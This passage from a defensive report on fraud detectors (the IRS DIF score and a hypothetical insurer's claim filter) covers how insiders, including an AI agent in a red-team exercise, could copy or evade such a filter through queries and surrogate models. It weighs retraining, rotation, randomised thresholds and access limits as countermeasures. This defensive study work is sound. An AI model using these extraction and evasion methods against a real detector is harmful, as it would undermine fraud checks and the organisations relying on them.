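Agencies that look for tax evasion and fraud argue that secrecy makes their systems harder to game. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. An archived description, *Examination/EP-EO/Appeals*, explains that the system gives weights to characteristics of a return, adds them up and ranks returns by the total. This general method, which resembles the insurer's filter, is public, but the weights are secret. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that the agency keeps its selection criteria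 private to avoid showing non-compliant filers how to escape selection.

The law supports this. Under the U.S. Code (2021), nobody can require the IRS to disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" enforcement. *Section 19544* of the California Revenue and Taxation Code gives the state's tax board the same protection. In advice that the IRS (2019) released, one of its lawyers wrote that the agency would also withhold a return's DIF score under the federal law. Withholding scores is consistent with the analyst's query curve, since each score reveals something about the weights.

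The IRS also seems to keep the formula from its own staff. A tax lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *IRS Uses Secret Computer Scores To Select Tax Returns for Auditing* (2011) called the process "highly secretive within the service". Filers can learn very little from their own results, because a filer normally submits one return a year and the IRS pursued only 0.3% of filers for tax year 2021, as Sahadi (2026) reports in *What are your chances of being audited*. But an employee who could see thousands of scores would find it far easier to work out the weights. The IRS's experience with the public is therefore weak evidence of whether an insurer can keep a filter secret from clerks who see 200 verdicts a week.

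Secrecy can also hide a detector's faults. The Treasury inspector responsible for the IRS (TIGTA) compared DIF scores with the results of completed audits. *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (TIGTA, 2019) reports that, for most classes of return, the highest-scored returns that revenue agents examined did not necessarily bring in more tax. The IRS disagreed, saying its own research data supported the models. The comparison required access to the scores, which taxpayers lack, but did not require publishing the formula. According to Tax Notes, the inspector also called for more frequent updates to the scoring models.

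Courts can examine a claim of secrecy in a similar way. In *Long v. IRS* (Ninth Circuit, 1984), Susan and Philip Long had asked the IRS for survey data it used to develop the formula. The agency refused because someone might use the data to discover the formula. A lower court had checked only that the agency's head had declared disclosure harmful. The appeals court ruled that judges must decide for themselves whether the harm is real, and that the agency must prove it. Judges should give weight to the agency's expertise and can examine sensitive evidence in private.

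An organisation can apply the same standard internally. A team that wants to withhold reasons from staff should show an independent reviewer how much the reasons lower the query count and how much detection depends on secrecy. The organisation can also disclose some things and withhold others. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. A GAO supplement (2026) describes 57 that the IRS could make public.

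In 2026, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reported on an investigation by the news site 404 Media into contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They may not use AI for this work, and reviewers check whether they have. Under the guidelines, reviewers must not explain why they suspect AI, because "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." The reviewers judge by eye and may not use detection software, but the same reason for secrecy within a workforce applies to machine-learning detectors.

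The secret got out when 404 Media obtained internal documents and reported warning signs such as repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work. Some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Anyone who read the coverage could learn what to avoid without querying the detector, so a query curve does not estimate how long a rule will stay secret when many people have to read it.

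### Reasons for flagged people and for analysts

A contractor who works fast and uses dashes often could lose the job without knowing what to dispute. The article doesn't identify anyone who was wrongly dismissed, and one dismissed contractor admitted using AI. Still, contractors who know the reason for their dismissal can offer drafts or a record of the work as evidence.

The law sometimes recognises this interest. EU data-protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to reconsider them. US law entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Neither rule requires the decision-maker to publish its formula. Whether the insurer's customers have a similar right depends on the country and on how involved an investigator is in the decision, but in any country, giving reasons helps catch errors. If a clerk has typed the wrong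 start date for a policy, the customer is unlikely to spot the mistake without knowing that the date counted against the claim.

An insider benefits from reading many reasons, but a customer needs only the one for their own claim. The insurer can therefore restrict which letters its staff can open without withholding reasons from customers. A clerk who can open every customer's letter sees 100 reasons a week, while a clerk who can open only letters about their own cases sees two, a reduction of 98%.

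If the letter says that the claim came ten days after the policy began, the customer can check that fact. The letter needn't add that the insurer would have paid if the claim had come after sixty days. That kind of information is useful to someone who can act on it, such as a loan applicant who could reduce a debt, but a customer can't change when the damage happened. If the customer appeals, a reviewer who doesn't enter or approve claims can see the full explanation and check whether the filter used correct information.

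Oksuz and colleagues note that explanations help with debugging and auditing because they reveal more than a verdict does. An analyst who sees only "held" has to check all 20 features, and may fail to notice that the filter is reacting to a faulty field. However, an analyst who sees reasons alongside verdicts needs a median of only 7,000 answers, or 14 weeks of work, to learn how the filter decides. Showing reasons only for held claims would reduce the number of explained answers from 500 a week to about five.

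The insurer can measure how much the reasons help analysts as well as how much they reveal about the detector. For a month, it could show reasons for a random half of the held claims that analysts review, then compare how long the reviews took and how many wrongly held claims the analysts released. If reasons save 20 minutes a case and help analysts catch mistakes that would otherwise reach customers, the insurer may prefer to keep them and remove the scores for paid claims instead. If analysts work just as well without reasons, the insurer loses little by hiding them.

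## Using the results to retrain the detector

Restricting access slows an insider down but doesn't erase what they have already learned. Retraining the detector can make that knowledge out of date, because the insider's surrogate model copies the old version. How much of it goes out of date depends on how many verdicts change between the two versions.

### How much a new version can reset

Churn is the share of inputs whose verdict changes from one version of a detector to the next. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the old version on 97% of inputs and retraining changes the verdict on 2%. The surrogate can disagree with the new version about an input only if it already disagreed with the old version about it or if the verdict has changed. Therefore

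disagreement with the new version ≤ disagreement with the old version + churn.

The surrogate disagrees with the new version on at most 3% + 2% = 5% of inputs, so the insider can still predict at least 95% of the new version's verdicts without any new queries. This holds for any detector and any way of building the surrogate, provided the team measures all three quantities on the same inputs.

The real loss is usually smaller. Because there are only two verdicts, the surrogate becomes right when the verdict changes on an input it had wrong. The disagreement after retraining is exactly 3% plus 2%, minus twice the share of inputs where the surrogate was wrong and the verdict changed. Surrogate mistakes and changed verdicts both tend to occur near the boundary. If half the changed verdicts were on inputs the surrogate had wrong, disagreement would stay at 3%.

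For a filter that holds 1% of claims, the team should apply the same reasoning to holds, because two versions could share no holds and churn would still be only 2%. Suppose version 8 of the insurer's filter keeps 85 of version 7's 100 weekly holds and replaces the other 15, a churn of 0.3%. A surrogate that predicted 90 of the old holds misses at most 10 of the 85 that remain, so it still predicts at least 75 of version 8's holds even if it misses all 15 new ones. That minimum is below the exercise's target of 90 but far above what a newcomer could manage.

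If a detector is accurate both before and after retraining, the two versions can disagree on only a small share of inputs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that this share, called churn, can't exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates, so two versions that are each wrong on 1% of inputs differ on at most 2%.

Churn can still be much larger than the difference in accuracy. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of small neural networks on random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, the two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, yet they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. The training sets had only 304 to 4,658 examples, so a filter trained on years of claims would probably change less, but the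 insurer would have to measure its own churn to find out.

### Why production teams keep churn low

A security team that wants to make old knowledge useless needs many verdicts to change, but the team that runs the detector usually wants as few changes as possible. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) explain that needless changes disorient users, disrupt software that relies on the model, and make improvements harder to confirm. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn (the share of verdicts that change) can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every changed verdict is a correction, and checking 10 of them is enough to establish that the new version is better, whereas at 19% reviewers would have to check almost 1,000.

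Changed verdicts also affect people. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of a lender whose new model is more accurate on average but refuses applicants whom the old one would have approved. Changed verdicts can also weaken security. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update and misses afterwards, which matters because criminals reuse old malware. The insurer can check for the same problem by running version 8 on every confirmed fraud that version 7 held and counting those that version 8 would pay.

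Several methods reduce churn by tying the new version to the old one. Cormier and colleagues adjusted the training labels towards the old model's predictions, which reduced churn in all nine of their experiments, generally by about 20% and at most by 46%, with similar accuracy. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, mixed the correct labels with the old model's scores and showed that this gives about the same result as training under an explicit limit on churn. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, kept both versions and combined their predictions.

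Jiang and colleagues train a new version of a model on the old version's answers, which is much the same way an insider builds a surrogate. A production team that uses their method therefore releases a partial copy of the old detector, and a surrogate of the old detector will predict the new one well. The security team needs to know this before it relies on a routine release to make an insider's surrogate obsolete.

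### Measuring how surrogates age

The surrogates from the last exercise make it possible to measure the reset directly.

1. The custodian retrieves the saved surrogates, or regenerates them from the stored scripts and seeds.
2. The referee collects new held-out claims and runs both the old and the new filter on them.
3. The referee scores every surrogate against both filters.
4. The script sends fresh queries to a frozen copy of the new filter, updates each surrogate, and notes when it reaches the target again.
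5. The script repeats step 4 with surrogates that start from nothing.

Scoring a surrogate against both the old and the retrained filter separates the effect of retraining from the effect of changes in the claims. In an invented example, one of the AI agent's surrogates predicted 90% of version 7's holds last year. On this year's claims, it predicts 86% of version 7's holds and 80% of version 8's. The change in the claims lowered its score by four points, and retraining lowered it by six more.

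Step 4 is a warm start, meaning that training begins with what the surrogate has already learned. Rigaki and Garcia favoured neural networks as surrogates partly because they are easier to update this way than boosted trees. For a linear surrogate, the script can train on old and new responses together and give the old ones less weight. It should set that weight by validation on new responses, with zero among the options, so that it can ignore the old responses if they make the surrogate less accurate. The team should also run a version in which the script isn't given the release date, since the insider may not know that the filter has changed.

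Suppose the agent's surrogate regains the target after 3,000 fresh queries, compared with a median of 22,000 from scratch. At 4,000 claims a week, this takes three-quarters of a week. Even if the insurer refitted the filter every four weeks, the agent would be below the target for only about 19% of the time. Rigaki and Garcia say that someone copying an antivirus product must work fast enough to survive its updates. The warm-start count measures how much of an obstacle each update is.

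If a role never reached the target in the original exercise, the team can count the queries it needs to match its previous best. The clerk's previous best was 78% of holds.

### Refitting on newer data

The smallest change is to refit the same type of model on newer data, using the same features. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a deployed detector of malicious web domains that is retrained every day. When the developers tested how long one version would stay accurate, its precision on new domains stayed within a 3% margin on average, even after three weeks. What the model had learned was still largely correct, and an insider's copy would probably have stayed useful as well, although two equally precise versions can flag different domains.

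Averaging models trained on different resamples of the data can make a refit change the detector's decisions even less. Prastalo and Jablonka used this method to cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset, with no loss of accuracy. Lower churn is good for users, but it also keeps old surrogates useful for longer.

A team can get more from a refit by training several candidates and releasing the one that the saved surrogates predict worst. The insurer, for example, could train 50 candidates for version 8 and choose only among those that perform about equally well and pass the check for security regression.

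The gain from retraining may not last long. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which models with nearly equal performance disagree often include most of those whose predictions change after an update. An insider who has trained 20 surrogates can compare them to see roughly which predictions to distrust, then use new queries on those.

### New features and data sources

Adding a feature that staff can see barely changes the estimates. With 21 features instead of 20, the clerk's estimate rises from 10,000 queries to 10,500 and the engineer's from 179 to 188. An insider with a warm start needs even fewer queries, because they mostly have to learn one new weight.

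Adding a data source that staff can't see has a much larger effect. Suppose the insurer starts comparing each claim with repair invoices that it obtains directly from garages, and these decide 30 of the week's 100 holds. A clerk who can't open the invoices can predict those 30 only as far as they correlate with the visible fields. If they don't correlate at all, no number of queries will enable the surrogate to predict 90 of the 100 holds. The engineer may still learn the weight on the new feature if the test endpoint accepts invented invoices, so the endpoint shouldn't accept them.

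If staff also can't alter the invoices, the new source should raise the detection rate against an insider who knows everything about the detector. But the insurer has to pay for the data, protect it, and decide what to do when a garage sends nothing. Auditors need access to the invoices as they stood on the day of the decision.

### Several models in rotation

Some detectors switch between several models to make copying and evasion harder. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several such designs and found that two behaved almost like a single fixed model. One replaced its models only when it had been idle for some time, and the other's optimiser chose the same model for every input. The design proposed in *StratDef* (2022) did vary its verdicts on identical files, by an average of 5.7% on one collection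 and 2.7% on another. An organisation that buys a detector of this kind should therefore submit the same inputs repeatedly to check that it switches models.

The churn bound limits what rotation can achieve. If any two models in the rotation differ on 2% of inputs, a surrogate that agrees with one of them on 97% agrees with each of the others on at least 95%. An insider can predict the most common verdict without copying each model separately, which for three models might take three times as many queries and a way to tell which model gave each verdict. Rashid and Such recommend combining different families of model, such as random forests and neural networks, to make the models less alike.

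Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, tested a fixed ensemble with no rotation. Three neural networks of different designs average their scores on every input, and their training penalises them for being easy to copy. On a standard set of small photographs, copies trained on full scores were 35 to 47 percentage points less accurate than copies of the unprotected model, but the gap was only 8 to 14 points for copies trained on labels alone. The ensemble itself was 95.5% accurate, against 94.9% for the unprotected model. These copying methods used between 8 and 20 million artificial inputs, so the results are a poor guide to an insider with a few thousand real claims. They suggest, though, that an ensemble would help least against someone like the clerk, who sees only verdicts.

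### Randomised thresholds

The insurer could randomly vary the threshold slightly for each claim, so that chance decides the closest cases. Insiders can partly undo this, because random variation averages out over enough similar inputs. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes the same weakness in defences that add noise to a model's answers.

The exercise's target shows how much randomness the insurer would need. Suppose the filter always holds 80 claims a week and chance decides another 40, each with a 50% chance of a hold. A surrogate that predicts holds for the 80 and any 20 of the 40 gets an average of 90 holds right and 10 wrong, which still meets the target. To put the target out of reach on average, the insurer would have to let chance decide more than 40 claims. Even with 40, it would pay about ten claims a week that it would normally hold, and hold about ten that it would normally pay.

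If the threshold changed at every submission, staff could resubmit a borderline claim until it passed. The insurer can prevent this by calculating the threshold from the policy number and a secret key, so the same claim always gets the same threshold. An auditor with the key can reproduce every decision, and the insurer can replace the key in minutes if it leaks.

| Change | Queries to target | Accuracy | Consistency | Auditability |
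|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | Few fresh queries with a warm start | Usually the same or better | High | Simple, with one model per version |
| New feature that staff can see | About 5% more for one feature added to 20 | Better if the feature is informative | Depends on the feature's weight | Simple if the feature has a plain meaning |
| New source that staff can't see | Can put the target out of reach | Better if few records are missing | Many verdicts may change at once | Requires stored copies of the source |
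| Rotation | Small effect if the models are alike | Roughly the average of the models | Identical inputs can get different verdicts | Requires a record of which model decided |
| Randomised threshold | Small effect unless chance decides many cases | Slightly worse | Similar claims can get different verdicts | Reproducible with the key |

### Training on the red team's queries

The exercise produces thousands of queries, some of which can improve the next version of the filter. The engineer's script tries combinations that rarely occur in ordinary claims. It might show, for instance, that the filter approves almost any claim whose policy has no recorded start date. Adding such claims to the training data with the correct labels can correct this weakness.

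An investigator has to label the probes by deciding which claims the filter should hold. If the team used the filter's own verdicts as labels, the next version would learn the same mistakes and stay closer to the old one. The team also has to limit how much the probes count in training. A script that looks for claims near the filter's cutoff may get a hold half the time, so thousands of its queries could train the filter to hold too many claims.

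Probes also reflect the habits of the people who made them. If the testers always enter round amounts and the same three postcodes, the filter may learn to recognise the testers instead of the weakness they found. Training on known attacks has a similar limitation. *StratDef* describes it as potentially effective but unable to protect against unknown threats.

The team therefore has to hold back some of the probes from training. Suppose the old filter judged 40% of the probes correctly and the new one judges 95% of its training probes correctly. If the new filter also gets 90% of the held-back probes right, retraining has fixed the weakness the probes exposed. If it gets only 45% right, it has mostly memorised examples. The team couldn't distinguish these outcomes using the training probes alone.

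One halving search produces dozens of nearly identical claims, so splitting the probes at random would put near copies in both the training and test sets. It is better to hold back everything from one tester and one search strategy for testing. Cormier and colleagues warn that testing many changes on the same fixed set leads to overfitting, so the team should collect new probes after a few releases, preferably from people who haven't seen the old ones.

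Queries from real suspected probing need more caution, because an insider may have chosen them to influence the next version. Someone who expects the insurer to train on suspicious claims could submit many harmless ones with a particular feature, so that the filter learns to associate that feature with harmless claims. Many of the monitor's flags are also false alarms. The team should keep this data out of automatic retraining, have an investigator label it from independent records, and limit how much can come from any one person. It can then train one version with the data and one without, and examine every confirmed fraud on which they disagree.

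### Triggers for retraining

Most detectors already retrain on a schedule or when their data changes. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compared the two and found that retraining malware classifiers only when the data had shifted reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average. A team can therefore often postpone a routine refit and put the effort into a change that makes more of an insider's knowledge out of date. Four events should prompt such a change, or at least a decision about whether to make one.

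| Trigger | Example at the insurer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known leak | The weights or a surrogate leave secure storage | Add a source that staff can't see, and replace any key |
| Departure from a sensitive role | A builder of the filter, an analyst or a tester leaves | Close accounts that day, and change more than the weights in the next release |
| Query total near the target | Someone has received half as many answers as the fastest tenth needed | Restrict access, then retrain |
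| Fall in detection under the full-knowledge test | The rate drops from 55% to below 50% | Find out which frauds now pass, and add checks that staff can't influence |

A refit alone is a weak response to a leak. If the version 7 weights leak and version 8 replaces 15 of version 7's 100 holds, anyone with the leaked weights can still predict the other 85.

Retraining the detector works better against an insider who has left than against one who stays. Someone who has left gets no more answers from the detector and can't update their surrogate, so it becomes a little less accurate with each release. An insider who stays can recover the lost accuracy with a warm start, updating the old surrogate instead of training a new one.

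Rashid and Such advise against using the number of queries as the only trigger for changing a model, since users can then discover or control when it changes. They also advise designers to assume that the settings will leak. The insurer can add model releases on random dates and use the query total only to bring the next release forward.

### When to change access instead

Retraining can't always keep up with the query-total trigger. An AI agent would set it off in less than two weeks, and an analyst who sees scores would do so in little more than a day. The insurer can't build and check a new filter every other day, and most of what the analyst had learned would still apply after a refit. Removing the score slows the analyst far more than retraining does, including on every later version of the filter.

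Monthly refits wouldn't stop the supervisor who needs five weeks to reach the target, because most of the 800 verdicts received in the first month would still be correct in the second. Changing access is more effective than retraining whenever the warm-start count is small compared with the number of answers the person receives while one version is in use. Retraining with new information is more effective when the person has already lost access or learned about the detector from a leak rather than from queries.

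If the insurer needs both, it should restrict access before it releases the new version. An analyst who can still see scores when version 8 goes live could solve for the new weights within hours.
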